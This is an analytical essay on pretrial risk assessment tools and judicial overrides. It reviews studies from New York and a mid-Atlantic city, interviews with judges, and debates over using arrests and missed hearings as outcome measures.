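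The remaining option is to restrict only the judges who predict worst. Angelova and colleagues leave for future work the question of how courts should constrain these judges if courts cannot teach them to predict better. Courts would first have to identify them, which takes a lot of data. Rambachan and Ludwig could test judges who had each heard thousands of cases, but a judge in a rural county may never hear that many.

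### From a simulation to a courtroom

The main objection is that these results come from simulations in which the model decides and everyone complies. A law that compelled real judges to comply would change much besides the accuracy of their predictions. Rambachan and Ludwig largely concede this. They write that judges will remain the final deciders, and they call perfect compliance a "thought exercise" that shows how useful a tool could be. Kleinberg and colleagues also say that realizing the gains requires clarity about how predictions connect to decisions.

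Critics also say that judges may be pursuing aims the model leaves out. A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent a single violent crime, or to avoid jailing more Black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that in their simulations every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the rule could achieve this while reducing racial disparities. This is a good answer for those two aims, but judges could have others that it doesn't cover.

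Rambachan and Ludwig's test accounts for more of a judge's preferences, including those based on age or the charge, but they acknowledge that it doesn't account for preferences based on facts missing from the records. For example, a single mother whose childcare often falls through is more likely than most defendants to miss a hearing, and a judge may also be especially reluctant to jail her. If a judge releases many such defendants, their high rate of missed hearings will look like a failure of prediction, even though the judge knew the risk and accepted it. The researchers therefore say that a failed test shows either systematic mistakes or preferences that the test assumes judges don't have. No one knows how often judges face such cases, so the objection weakens the finding but doesn't refute it.

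New York City's Criminal Justice Agency, which runs the city's assessment, developed a new version with several partners, including the University of Chicago's crime researchers. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), who also worked on the 2018 study, acknowledge the agency's funding for building the algorithm. The new tool is closer to a points scale than to the model in the simulation. New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) lists eight factors, chosen after an analysis of 1.6 million cases, and the agency makes the scoring public so that defendants can challenge it. New York also restricted when judges could set bail in 2019, so its judges may now make different errors than they did from 2008 to 2013.

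Judges can disagree with the new tool, and they often do. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*, which covers 251,917 first hearings, reports that the tool recommended release on recognizance in 88% of cases from 2021 to 2023. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the tool made the same recommendation in nearly 80% of felony cases, but that judges followed it only about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones. With judges following the tool's recommendations this rarely, New York could not expect gains as large as those in the 2018 simulation, even if the tool were as accurate as the simulated one.

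Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* quotes the conclusion of the researchers who compiled these figures that low agreement with the tool produces "excessive" supervision, bail and detention. But a count of overrides cannot show how many were mistakes. The new tool predicts only whether someone will return to court. A judge who sets bail in a violent felony case may be worried about something else, or may know something about the defendant that none of the eight factors captures.

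## The view that judges correct what the tool misses

Defenders of discretion think that overrides often correct errors, and that many real judges resemble Judge Moreno in the invented court, who did better than the tool because she knew things the score left out. The PSA's nine inputs do not include the gun in the car or the victim's account of last year, and if a clerk enters a wrong answer, the recommendation may be wrong.

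### Why the law wants a person to decide

A risk score describes how people with similar records behaved in the past. A bail judge has to decide how little restraint will bring this particular defendant back to court without endangering anyone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for courts that use the PSA, treats this as a legal principle. The California Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *In re Humphrey* requires judges to consider what a defendant can pay. It also allows detention only when nothing less restrictive would work, as Lacoe, Skog and Bird explain in *Bail Reform in San Francisco*. An Illinois judge who detains someone must explain in writing why milder conditions would not be enough, according to the National Institute of Justice.

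The Public Safety Assessment does not estimate how much a defendant's chance of a new arrest would fall if he moved in with his brother or stayed away from the victim, and it does not include information about his savings. The judge has to learn these things at the hearing.

The legal argument establishes who must decide, but not that the decision will be accurate. A judge can consider all the facts and still follow the tool's recommendation, or make a careful individual finding that is wrong about the risk.

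### Unusual cases and wrong scores

A formula is least reliable for defendants unlike those in the data used to build it. One pretrial officer Riley interviewed gave the example of a first arrest for arson. The tool recommends release because the defendant has no record. The officer's agency would agree to release only if the defendant accepted a release plan, because it knew so little about him. Riley thinks officers' judgment can be useful in cases like this.

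Someone who knows the case might also notice that a score is wrong. In July 2017, San Francisco police arrested Lamonte Mims, 19, for gun possession. KPBS (2017) reported that he was already on felony probation for breaking into cars and had spent three months in jail. A judge followed the PSA-based recommendation and released him under supervision. Five days later, according to police, he robbed and murdered a 71-year-old man. According to *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*, the district attorney's office said the assessment had left out his jail term and that a correct one would have recommended detention.

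The case shows why a human check could help, but also that a judge may not provide one. ABC7 News reported that the judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer had all seen the scores. No one knows how often San Francisco's judges receive a wrong score. Sheriff's staff found the city's assessments 98% accurate, but they had checked only 22 of the 8,134 completed in 2025, and the Superior Court of California (2026) criticized their review.

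### What judges say they do

Sino Esthappan, a sociologist at Northwestern University, interviewed 27 judges for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. The judges were 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. The interviews were by video between July 2022 and July 2023 and lasted 52 minutes on average. Esthappan also interviewed 46 lawyers and pretrial officers and watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court.

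The judges deferred to scores most readily when they were short of time or information. One said that when he had not read a file, he went straight to the score. Another found very high and very low scores useful but thought she learned little from those in the middle. A third advised judges to follow the tool for anyone they already meant to release on recognizance, and otherwise to treat it like lane markings that a driver sometimes has to cross.

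The judges distrusted scores that seemed to give some factors too much or too little weight. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old man who was caught with a tenth of a gram of crack and scored high because of a long criminal history. She dismissed such scores as too harsh. She also thought scores were too low when they ignored juvenile records, victims or weapons. Months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a defense lawyer to detain his client, a low-scoring man charged with felony battery involving a gun with an extended magazine.

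Reputation also affected these decisions. Judges feared that a defendant they released would hurt someone and make the news, and those in the Southern court had a name for this worry, taken from the local newspaper. They faced no similar penalty for jailing someone harmless. Some also used scores to protect themselves from criticism, and one admitted citing them to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted in jail. Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores when useful and otherwise set them aside.

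DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, heard similar accounts from judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes, but the paper doesn't report how many judges took part. "Override" in the title refers to judges overriding their own intuition, not the tool. The term comes from Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), who argued that judges decide mostly by intuition and should use deliberation to check it. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk score could prompt this deliberation. Judges would then be using the score to correct their intuition, the reverse of what defenders of discretion have in mind. The interviews did not test this idea.

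All the judges found some value in the PSA, but those who liked it most tended to recommend it for less experienced colleagues and to see it as confirming what they had already decided. One of these supporters said he would still depart from it if a defendant had known mental health problems or faced a weapons charge. Another judge leaned toward lenient overrides for people repeatedly arrested for public nuisance, who score as very high risk because they miss court so often. She thought jailing them was counterproductive. Several judges said that in domestic violence cases they wanted the police report and the victim's statement, and would consider an override if the victim was afraid.

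### What happens before the judge sees the case

Judges get much of their extra information from pretrial officers, who have already made their own choices. Riley first interviewed 26 supervisors and data analysts by video. They worked in 11 states, many in places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations. She then interviewed 48 people in Virginia, mostly officers and supervisors but also 16 public defenders and one judge. She also shadowed officers and attended bail hearings at eight sites.

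Some officers overrode the tool for reasons unrelated to missed hearings or new arrests. One advised detention for homeless daily heroin users because she thought they would die if released. Another knew that many people accused of sexually abusing children had no record, but he never recommended bond for them because of how it would look. In one place without a formal override policy, pretrial supervisors added their own written accounts to the file that judges read.

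Even a missing score can mislead a judge. Virginia's older tool requires an interview in jail, and officers suspected that jail staff sometimes reported that defendants had refused the interview when nobody had offered them one. A public defender told Riley that courts hold a refusal against the defendant. A judge who thinks a refusal reveals something about the defendant's character that the tool missed may be relying on a false report from a guard who wanted to avoid work.

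But judges don't always accept officers' advice. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) reports that officers in a large southeastern county recommended detention for 78% of 8,486 defendants, but judges released 61%. If officers are too cautious, a judge who departs from their advice may be moving closer to what the score alone would support.

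### Domestic violence by someone with no record

Domestic violence is one of the most common examples judges give. Police in Illinois could once release people accused of misdemeanor domestic violence, but a judge must now see each of them, according to the Domestic Violence Pretrial Practices Working Group (2024).

Suppose police arrest Cole, a 34-year-old, for assaulting his partner. He has no convictions or pending charges and has never missed court, so he gets the lowest PSA scores for failure to appear and new arrest. The assault charge counts toward the violence flag but is not enough to trigger it.

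The judge also has a police report. *Pretrial Release in Domestic Violence Cases* summarizes a real case in which a man choked the victim in a car in front of children and threatened to kill her. She told police she was very afraid. He had faced two assault charges in the previous year, both dismissed. If Cole's file contained the same facts, none of them would change his PSA scores, because the tool counts convictions and not dismissed charges.

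These facts could well matter. Specialized domestic violence assessments cover earlier incidents, worsening assaults and threats to kill, which general pretrial tools usually omit, according to *Exploring the Relationship of Domestic Violence Charges on Release and Detention Decision-Making* (Janda, Bechtel and colleagues, 2024). The paper also examines 20,188 jail bookings from 2017 and 2018 in two counties that had not yet adopted the PSA. The table shows outcomes for the people who were released.

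| Outcome before the case ended | Domestic violence charge | Other charges |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 19.2% | 27.6% |
| Any new arrest | 11.2% | 16.4% |
| New violent arrest | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| New violent arrest for domestic violence | 2.5% | 0.8% |

Among people of similar age, race, sex and criminal history, a domestic violence charge was associated with 2.2 times the odds of a new violent arrest. This seems to support the judges, though part of the higher risk may already be in the PSA score, which considers whether the current charge is violent. The comparison did not account for that, and by the counties' own definitions, 57% of domestic violence bookings involved a violent charge, compared with 13% of other bookings. The comparison also groups all domestic violence cases together, so it can't show whether choking or a threat to kill identifies the most dangerous defendants.

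The override improves the prediction only if those details identify people who are riskier than the ones the judge releases in their place. Suppose 50 of 1,000 men with Cole's charge and scores would be arrested for new violence if released. The judge finds choking and a death threat in the police reports of 100 of the men and detains them. To keep her release rate the same, she releases 100 people whom the tool would have detained, and 10 of them are arrested for violence.

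| Would be arrested for violence, of the 100 men detained | Violent arrests prevented | Violent arrests added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the details predict nothing) | 5 | 10 | 5 more |
| 8 (the details predict a little) | 8 | 10 | 2 more |
| 15 (the details predict a lot) | 15 | 10 | 5 fewer |

In the middle row, the judge is right that these men are more dangerous than others with the same scores, but her overrides still increase violence. In the last row, her overrides reduce violence, although 85 of the 100 men she jails would not have been arrested for it. A study that counted every missed hearing and arrest might record even these overrides as mistakes, since people with domestic violence charges miss court and get arrested less often than other defendants.

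### Whether a stated reason is a good one

A judge may know more than the tool and still predict worse. If she detains Cole because his charge is violent, she counts a fact the PSA has already counted. She may also confuse how serious the charge is with how likely he is to offend again. Federal law presumes detention for certain charges, and Austin, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp checked whether those charges predict misconduct. Their results, summarized in Federal Probation's *Special Issue on Advancing Evidence-Based Decision Making in Pretrial Services* (2024), show that officers and judges treated these defendants differently, but the presumption was not associated with missed court dates or new arrests, violent or otherwise. Such charges influence many decisions, and the finding does not support using them to predict misconduct, though the selective labels problem may be hiding a real difference.

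Judges' confidence in their corrections doesn't show that the corrections improve accuracy. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%, but he was guessing, and the researchers did not measure accuracy. The New York City evidence counts against that confidence, since a model of judges' usual habits did better than the judges themselves. That result is an average, so some judges may still use private information well.

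Interviews also can't separate the reason a judge gives from her motive. A judge who detains someone because she fears bad press can truthfully say that she was thinking of public safety. In Esthappan's study, judges were more skeptical of scores in the Southern court, where they hardly knew the officers who prepared them. They may have had good grounds for skepticism, but their unfamiliarity with the officers doesn't make the scores wrong.

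Testing whether choking justifies an override would require a court to record it in every domestic violence case, including those where the judge followed the recommendation. Researchers could then compare released defendants who had the same scores, with and without choking in the police report. As in contraction, they would need the records of lenient judges. They would also have to count violent domestic arrests, because missed hearings can't show whether a judge was right to fear for a victim. These arrests are so rare that the study would need about 900 released defendants in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% arrest rate from a 2.5% rate.

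If choking passed the test, the court could add it to the tool, and judges would no longer need to override for that reason. Discretion would then matter most for facts too unusual to put on a form. These are also the hardest to test, because a court may see each of them only once. Researchers would have to group all the overrides that judges justified by unusual facts, then estimate whether the people detained were riskier, on average, than those released in their place.

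## The view that rearrest and missed court dates are the wrong yardstick

Some critics, mainly civil rights organizations and legal scholars, argue that arrests and missed hearings are poor measures of what a court should care about. People who trust the tool and people who trust the judge mostly agree on these measures. They count it as a mistake to release someone who then misses court or gets arrested, or to jail someone who would have done neither. The critics argue that a judge or tool that makes fewer of these mistakes may still be making bad decisions.

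### From supporters to opponents

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against needless pretrial jailing, used to promote risk assessment. It urged New Jersey to adopt a tool in 2014 and helped spread such tools to most states, according to Simonite (*Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't*, 2020). In February 2020, the institute wrote "We were wrong" in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. It had expected the tools to get more people out of jail without money bail. Some places did release many more people, but many did not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups. The institute already opposed using the tools to decide who stays in jail, and it now also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews and drug tests.

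A coalition of civil rights groups had raised similar concerns in 2018. *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a statement from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, has 119 signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP. The coalition would prefer that courts not use the tools. Where courts do use them, it says, a tool may recommend release but never detention. Anyone the tool does not recommend for release should get a prompt hearing with a lawyer, and the prosecutor should have to prove a substantial risk of flight or, where the law allows, a specific danger to an identified person. Under these rules, judges would have no lenient overrides to make, because the tool would never recommend detention. A harsh override would require clear and convincing evidence.

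Neither organization appears to have changed its view. The Pretrial Justice Institute still had its 2020 position on its website in late 2025, and the coalition's statement was still online in mid-2026. But the institute still compares judges with tools. In its October 2025 newsletter, *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) points out how often New York City judges depart from the local tool. Since that tool recommends releasing most defendants, an opponent of risk assessment could still prefer the tool's advice to the judges' decisions.

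### Arrests record policing as well as behavior

Tools said to predict crime usually predict arrest, because nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. Mayson told The Intercept that arrest is "something the state does to you." In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), she points out that most crimes go unreported and that police make an arrest for only some of the rest. In the 2017 FBI figures she cites, police cleared 45.6% of violent offenses and 17.6% of property offenses by arrest. Police also arrest some people by mistake.

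The gaps matter more because police don't catch the same share of offenders everywhere. Mayson notes that Black and white people use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often.

Uneven policing can distort a study of overrides. Suppose 20% of the defendants in each of two neighborhoods would commit a minor drug offense if released. Police patrol Eastside heavily and catch half of these offenders, but they catch only a fifth in Westside. A judge releases 50 Eastside defendants whom the tool would detain, and detains 50 Westside defendants whom it would release.

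| Judge's override | Change in offenses | Change in arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Releases 50 from Eastside | 10 more | 5 more |
| Detains 50 from Westside | 10 fewer | 2 fewer |
| Net effect | None | 3 more |

A researcher using arrest records would conclude that these overrides raised misconduct. The tool would look better than the judge, but only because it predicted where the police patrol. It could do this without using addresses, because heavy patrols also give Eastside residents more of the convictions and pending charges that raise a score.

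Mayson does not conclude that judges should return to intuition, since the criminal records they read are products of the same policing. She also warns against assuming that every racial gap in arrests comes from the police, because some may reflect differences in offending, and the two causes need different remedies. If arrests track behavior reasonably well, she thinks a tool may be useful. If they do not, and nobody can correct the data, she thinks courts should not base risk assessments on arrests at all. According to legal commentary she cites, skewed enforcement affects minor crimes most, especially drug offenses.

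### Flight and the forgotten hearing

Tez Campbell, a Kentucky defendant whom The Intercept interviewed, spent six months in jail because he could not pay $15,000 bail. After his release, he entered a treatment center and missed a court date while there. The court issued a warrant and set a $1,500 bond, which a charity paid. In a study of pretrial misconduct, his absence would count the same as fleeing the country.

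Gouldin (2020), in *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making*, divides people who miss court into those who flee the jurisdiction, "local absconders" who stay but persistently avoid court, and a "low-cost" group whose absences are easier to prevent and do less damage. No tool in use when she wrote separated these groups. Flight seems to be rare. *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Pretrial Justice Institute, 2020) cites data showing that only 3% of people released on felony charges miss court and are still missing a year later.

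A judge might detain a father because she expects him to miss his hearing for lack of childcare. If she is right, her override counts as a success, even though a babysitter would have solved the problem. Gouldin describes places that now pay for childcare, transportation or court reminders.

Court policy also affects the count. Some courts give people a grace period to come back before issuing a warrant. Because the PSA counts only missed hearings that lead to a warrant or a similar response, a grace period can lower the recorded rate even if the same people miss the same hearings.

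### How much risk justifies jail

The tools' predictions are also weak. The Pretrial Justice Institute puts the accuracy of the PSA's failure-to-appear model at 0.644, which means that given one defendant who will miss court and one who will not, the model would rank the first as the higher risk about 64% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

According to the institute, more than nine in ten people with the PSA's violence flag are not arrested for violence while on release. The Intercept reported that in Cook County, Illinois, 99% of those whom the PSA rated high risk and judges released faced no new violent charge, nearly the same share as among everyone else. These figures leave out the people judges detained, who may have been more dangerous. A flag can also be informative and still be wrong about most of the people it marks. If 2% of people without the flag and 8%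 of people with it were arrested for violence, it would mark a fourfold difference in risk, but 92% of those flagged would have no such arrest. Judges face the same difficulty, as the invented domestic violence cases showed.

A defendant labeled "high risk" can still be unlikely to miss court. The institute's comparison of tools gives a failure-to-appear rate of 4.6% for the riskiest group under the federal courts' tool and 7.5% for the safest group under the PSA in Kentucky data. Federal defendants differ from Kentucky's, and the definitions may differ too, but a judge who sees only the label can't tell what probability it represents.

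Even with an exact probability, a court would still have to decide how high a risk justifies detention. The right cutoff, a / (a + b) in the study of New York judges' mistakes, depends on how bad a needless detention (*a*) is compared with a harmful release (*b*). Different weightings of these harms give very different cutoffs.

| Which error is worse? | Detain if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| A harmful release is ten times as bad as a needless detention | 9% |
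| A harmful release is twice as bad | 33% |
| A needless detention is ten times as bad | 91% |

People have defended all of these ratios in related settings. Mayson describes a pilot project in Philadelphia whose stakeholders decided that failing to predict a new domestic violence arrest was ten times worse than wrongly predicting one. She also cites two researchers who thought a ratio of two to one could be reasonable for violent reoffending. The last row follows William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, though he was writing about convictions. Since fewer than 10% of people with the PSA's violence flag are arrested for violence, the flag alone comes close to justifying jail only under the first ratio.

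The civil rights coalition calls the choice of cutoff "fundamentally political." A recommendation to detain therefore depends partly on someone's moral judgment about where to set the cutoff, and a judge who overrides it may accept the prediction but disagree with that judgment.

### The same override as an error and a correction

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people, and a judge detains each of them for 30 days. If she had released them, 25 would have missed a hearing, another 3 would have committed a violent crime, and 72 would have done neither. Her overrides prevent 28 bad outcomes but also cause 72 × 30 = 2,160 days of unnecessary detention.

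To say whether this was worth it, somebody has to convert the outcomes into the same unit. Let *m* be the number of days of unnecessary detention that are as bad as one missed hearing, and *v* the number that are as bad as one violent crime. The override does more good than harm if

25m + 3v > 2,160

| m (days) | v (days) | Harm prevented, in days | Unnecessary detention, in days | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
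| 10 | 365 | 1,345 | 2,160 | Error |
| 50 | 365 | 2,345 | 2,160 | Correction |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,250 | 2,160 | Correction |

The defendants and the judge's decision are the same in every row. The calculation counts no harm from the 30 days in jail for the 28 who would have missed court or committed a crime. Many critics would object to this, since a text message might have brought some of the 25 to court. Counting everyone's time in jail raises the total to 3,000 days, which makes the judge's decision an error in the second row but still a correction in the third.

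### Why researchers keep these measures

The law makes judges responsible for these outcomes. The federal bail statute, which Gouldin quotes, requires judges to release a defendant without conditions unless that would not reasonably assure his appearance or would endanger someone. It is therefore fair for researchers to check whether defendants appeared. Rearrest has weaker legal support as a measure, because a person arrested for drug possession may have endangered nobody, although Congress did have drug trafficking in mind when it wrote the statute. When Gouldin wrote, New York did not allow judges to consider danger to the public.

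Critics of the tools also use rearrest as a measure. Shang's newsletter reports that New York City defendants released under the state's bail reform had lower rearrest rates than similar people who had faced bail or detention under the old law. The Prison Policy Initiative, which signed the 2018 statement, lists the same study in *Pretrial detention*, with rates of 57% and 66%, respectively, over 50 months. This use of rearrest is defensible because the study compares similar people under two policies in one city, so biased policing should affect both groups similarly. A study of overrides compares the people a judge releases with the people a tool would release, and if the two groups live in different neighborhoods, as in the Eastside example, the bias does not cancel out.

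Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022), who support risk assessment, argue in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that there is little scientific evidence that the tools increase detention or racial disparities. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), a review by NAPSA, the national association of pretrial services agencies, reports that most studies found no bias in the tools themselves. This is relevant to whether courts should abandon the tools, but it doesn't answer the objection to arrest data, because testing a tool against arrests cannot reveal a bias that the arrests share. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), which makes the case for doing without the tools, accepts that there is no evidence they reduce public safety, but says it is doubtful whether they bring lasting reductions in jailing.

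Researchers can meet much of the objection about values by weighting outcomes according to harm. Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate removes the question of how many people to jail, but it leaves open how to weigh a missed hearing against a violent crime. Suppose a judge detains 100 people the tool would have released, of whom 15 would have missed court and 6 would have committed a violent crime. In their place she releases 100 people, of whom 30 miss court and 2 commit a violent crime. The result is 15 more missed hearings and 4 fewer violent crimes, or 11 more cases of misconduct if every outcome counts equally. She has also detained 11 more people who would have done neither, which adds 330 days of unnecessary detention at 30 days each. If a missed hearing is as bad as 10 days of unnecessary detention, the added hearings and detention together equal 480 days. Her choices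 are therefore an improvement on the tool for anyone who thinks a violent crime is worse than 120 days of unnecessary detention.

A researcher can publish results for a range of weights and let readers apply their own, as in the analysis of the Dane County trial, which leaves open how much a needless detention counts. If a judge does worse than the tool under every plausible set of weights, disagreement about values is no longer a defense of her decisions. The data cannot show whether the judge or the tool did better if the answer changes with the weights.

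Weighting works only for differences that appear in the records. Courts rarely record whether a defendant who missed a court date fled or forgot, so a researcher cannot give flight a higher weight. Counting only violent arrests avoids much of the distortion from drug policing, but these arrests are so rare that few judges have enough cases for a reliable comparison. Better data also would not satisfy the coalition's demand for proof at a hearing. Even if a tool or a judge could identify a group in which a third would commit a violent crime, the prosecutor would still have to show why the individual defendant belonged in jail.

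## Do overrides raise misconduct? Evidence from a mid-Atlantic city

Judges in one large mid-Atlantic city could override their risk tool for any reason, and on average their overrides raised misconduct. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with the tool's at the same release rate and found that misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. The 90% figure also appears in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, but the detailed numbers come from the 2023 working paper.

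The New York studies compared judges with a model that no judge had seen. In this city, the benchmark is the tool whose recommendations the judges saw when deciding, so the results are direct evidence about overrides.

### The court and its tool

The city, which the researchers don't name, was among the first in the country to give judges pretrial risk scores. They studied the version of its tool in use from October 2016 to March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the pretrial agency's in-person interviews. They left out later hearings in the same case, defendants who would have stayed in jail on a hold whatever the judge decided, and judges with fewer than 100 cases. That left 37,855 cases, involving 27,503 defendants and 62 judges.

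The tool adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, prior arrests and convictions, pending charges, and being on probation or parole. One total, from 0 to 73, predicts failure to appear, and another, from 0 to 30, predicts a new arrest. The tool then converts each total to a score from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, whatever their other score. It recommends release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person. It never recommends money bail.

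The judge receives these scores in a written report that also gives the defendant's race, sex and address and describes the charges. A pretrial officer can recommend in the report that the judge depart from the tool, if a supervisor approves. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to urge detention. Judges generally decide from the report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. The defendant appears by video from the jail, the prosecutor is almost never there, and the public defender adds little.

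The court runs day and night and judges rotate through the shifts, so whether a defendant gets a strict or lenient judge is largely chance. The researchers checked this by testing whether defendants' recorded traits predicted their judge's leniency within the same shift and period. Across all cases, they did not (p = 0.28, so chance alone would often produce differences this large). The result was less reassuring among defendants recommended for detention (p = 0.06).

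### How often judges departed from the tool

| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Got out before trial | Stayed in jail | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 28,208 | 3,784 | 12% |
| Detain | 5,863 | 3,142 | 2,721 | 54% |

Judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall. They rejected most recommendations to detain, but such recommendations were uncommon, so harsh overrides still outnumbered lenient ones. Someone who could not pay bail counts as detained.

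Judges paid attention to the tool. The release rate dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation changes from release to detain. The study therefore compares the tool alone with judges who were already using it, and does not measure how those judges would have done without it.

Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct. The rate was about 14% for those the tool would also have released and 29% for those released by a lenient override. The tool's scores clearly distinguish riskier defendants from safer ones, but that doesn't prove the lenient overrides were mistakes. A judge who frees a high scorer and jails a low scorer may still have chosen well if the low scorer was more dangerous. Judging the overrides requires an estimate of what the 3,784 people in the top row who stayed in jail would have done if released.

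About 83% of the defendants who committed misconduct had a new arrest, and the other 17% only missed court. The objections to arrest data therefore matter more here than in the New York simulation, where misconduct mostly meant missed court dates.

### From the judges' records to a gap of 2.4 points

The researchers filled in the missing outcomes by extrapolating across the judges, whose release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%. They estimate that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if the court released everyone, with a standard error of 1.0 point and a 95% confidence interval of about 12.7% to 16.7%. The table also shows their estimates for lower cutoffs on the new-arrest scale.

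| Share the tool would release | Estimated misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% (the cutoff in use) | 13.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

If a judge releases 84.5% of her defendants and 16.2% of those released commit misconduct, her gap is 16.2 − 13.8, or 2.4 points. The court's average gap, weighted by caseload, is also 2.4 points (standard error 0.5). The court releases about 828 of every 1,000 defendants. With this gap, about 20 more of those released commit misconduct than if the tool had chosen the same number to release, and about 20 more people who would not have committed misconduct stay in jail.

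As the tool becomes stricter, the estimated misconduct rate among the people it releases falls from 14.7% to 11.5%. But people released by stricter judges had about the same misconduct rate as those released by lenient judges, so the extra people the stricter judges jailed were apparently no riskier than the ones they released.

### Nine judges in ten

Estimates for individual judges are noisy because some judges had a few hundred cases or fewer. In the raw data, 76% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the tool. After correcting for sampling noise, Angelova and colleagues put the share at 90%.

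Removing noise strengthens the result because it narrows the spread of the judges' gaps. Suppose the gaps follow a bell curve centered on 2.4 points. With a standard deviation of 3.4 points, about 76% of the curve lies above zero. But some of that spread is luck, which makes some judges look better than they are and others worse. If the true standard deviation is only 1.9 points, about 90% of the curve lies above zero. The researchers' correction assumes a bell curve, but a second method that doesn't gave 92%.

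The standard error on the 90% figure is 6.1 points, so the data are consistent with anything from about 78% to 100% of judges. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, and they conclude that most judges could have lowered misconduct by "flipping a coin or using a random number generator." That conclusion is much less certain, because the 69% estimate has a standard error of 14.1 points. The range is about 42% to 97%, so fewer than half of the judges may have done worse than the lottery.

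### Other outcomes and other models

The researchers repeated the analysis with different definitions of misconduct and different ways of drawing the line. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 90% (6.1) | 69% (14.1) |
| Failure to appear only | 76% (6.5) | 20% (13.1) |
| New arrest only | 89% (5.9) | 84% (12.3) |
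| New violent arrest only | 94% (6.1) | 92% (12.7) |
| Misconduct weighted by social cost | 91% (6.1) | 80% (13.2) |
| A curve instead of a straight line | 98% (5.7) | 92% (15.9) |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% (7.1) | 41% (16.4) |

Most judges do worse than the tool in every row. The estimated share who do worse rises slightly when only violent arrests count. This weakens the defense that judges use their discretion to tolerate missed hearings in order to prevent violence, since they should then look better on violence alone. Most judges still do worse when each type of misconduct is weighted by its cost to society.

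The comparison with a lottery is far less stable, and the result for missed court dates is the most informative. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, argues that researchers should have more confidence in outcomes like failure to appear, which depend less on how police spend their time. On that measure, about three-quarters of the judges still do worse than the tool, but only a fifth do worse than a lottery. The researchers ranked defendants by the tool's new-arrest score, since that score alone triggers a recommendation to detain. The tool's lead might have been larger if they had used its failure-to-appear score instead.

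Most judges also did worse than the tool when the cases were split by charge. In felony cases, 78% of judges did worse than the tool but only 14% did worse than a lottery. In other cases, both figures were about 80%. Judges seem to have sorted defendants least well when the charge was minor. The researchers also divided defendants by age, education and race, in case judges were deliberately more lenient with some groups. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

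A more sophisticated tool would have widened the gap only slightly. The city's tool is a scale simple enough to add up by hand, yet it captured most of what the facts it uses could predict. The researchers trained gradient-boosted decision trees, the kind of model used in the New York simulation, on the same facts. The model's misconduct rate was 0.4 points lower than the tool's on average, and 95% of judges did worse than the model.

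### Were the people in jail safer than the people released?

Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, yet the extrapolation puts the estimated rate for all defendants at only 14.7%. This implies, strangely, that detained defendants would have been less likely on average to commit misconduct than those who were released.

Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges release 828, and about 132 of those commit misconduct. If the judges released all 1,000, an estimated 147 would. This means that only about 15 of the 172 people in jail, or 9%, would commit misconduct if released. The researchers also fitted a curve instead of a straight line, which gives an overall rate of 13.5%. At that rate, only about 2% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct.

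The defendants' records make this hard to believe. Low scorers who stayed in jail had an average of 12.9 prior arrests, compared with 7.0 for low scorers who got out, and 52% of them were on probation or parole, compared with 18%. High scorers who stayed in jail also had more prior arrests than high scorers who got out. If the 2,721 high scorers in jail had been released and committed misconduct at the same 29% rate as the high scorers whom judges released, they alone would have accounted for about 795 cases. The 14.7% estimate allows for only about 580 cases among all 6,505 people in jail.

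The true rate for everyone is therefore probably higher than 14.7%. Sampling error could explain the gap between the estimate and the true rate, since at 16.7%, the top of the confidence interval, the people in jail would be riskier than those released. The line may also be too flat, which would happen if lenient judges were better than strict ones at telling who is risky. The researchers report that the judges who beat the tool are spread evenly across release rates, which counts against this explanation. But they used the extrapolation to identify those judges, so this evidence is not independent of it.

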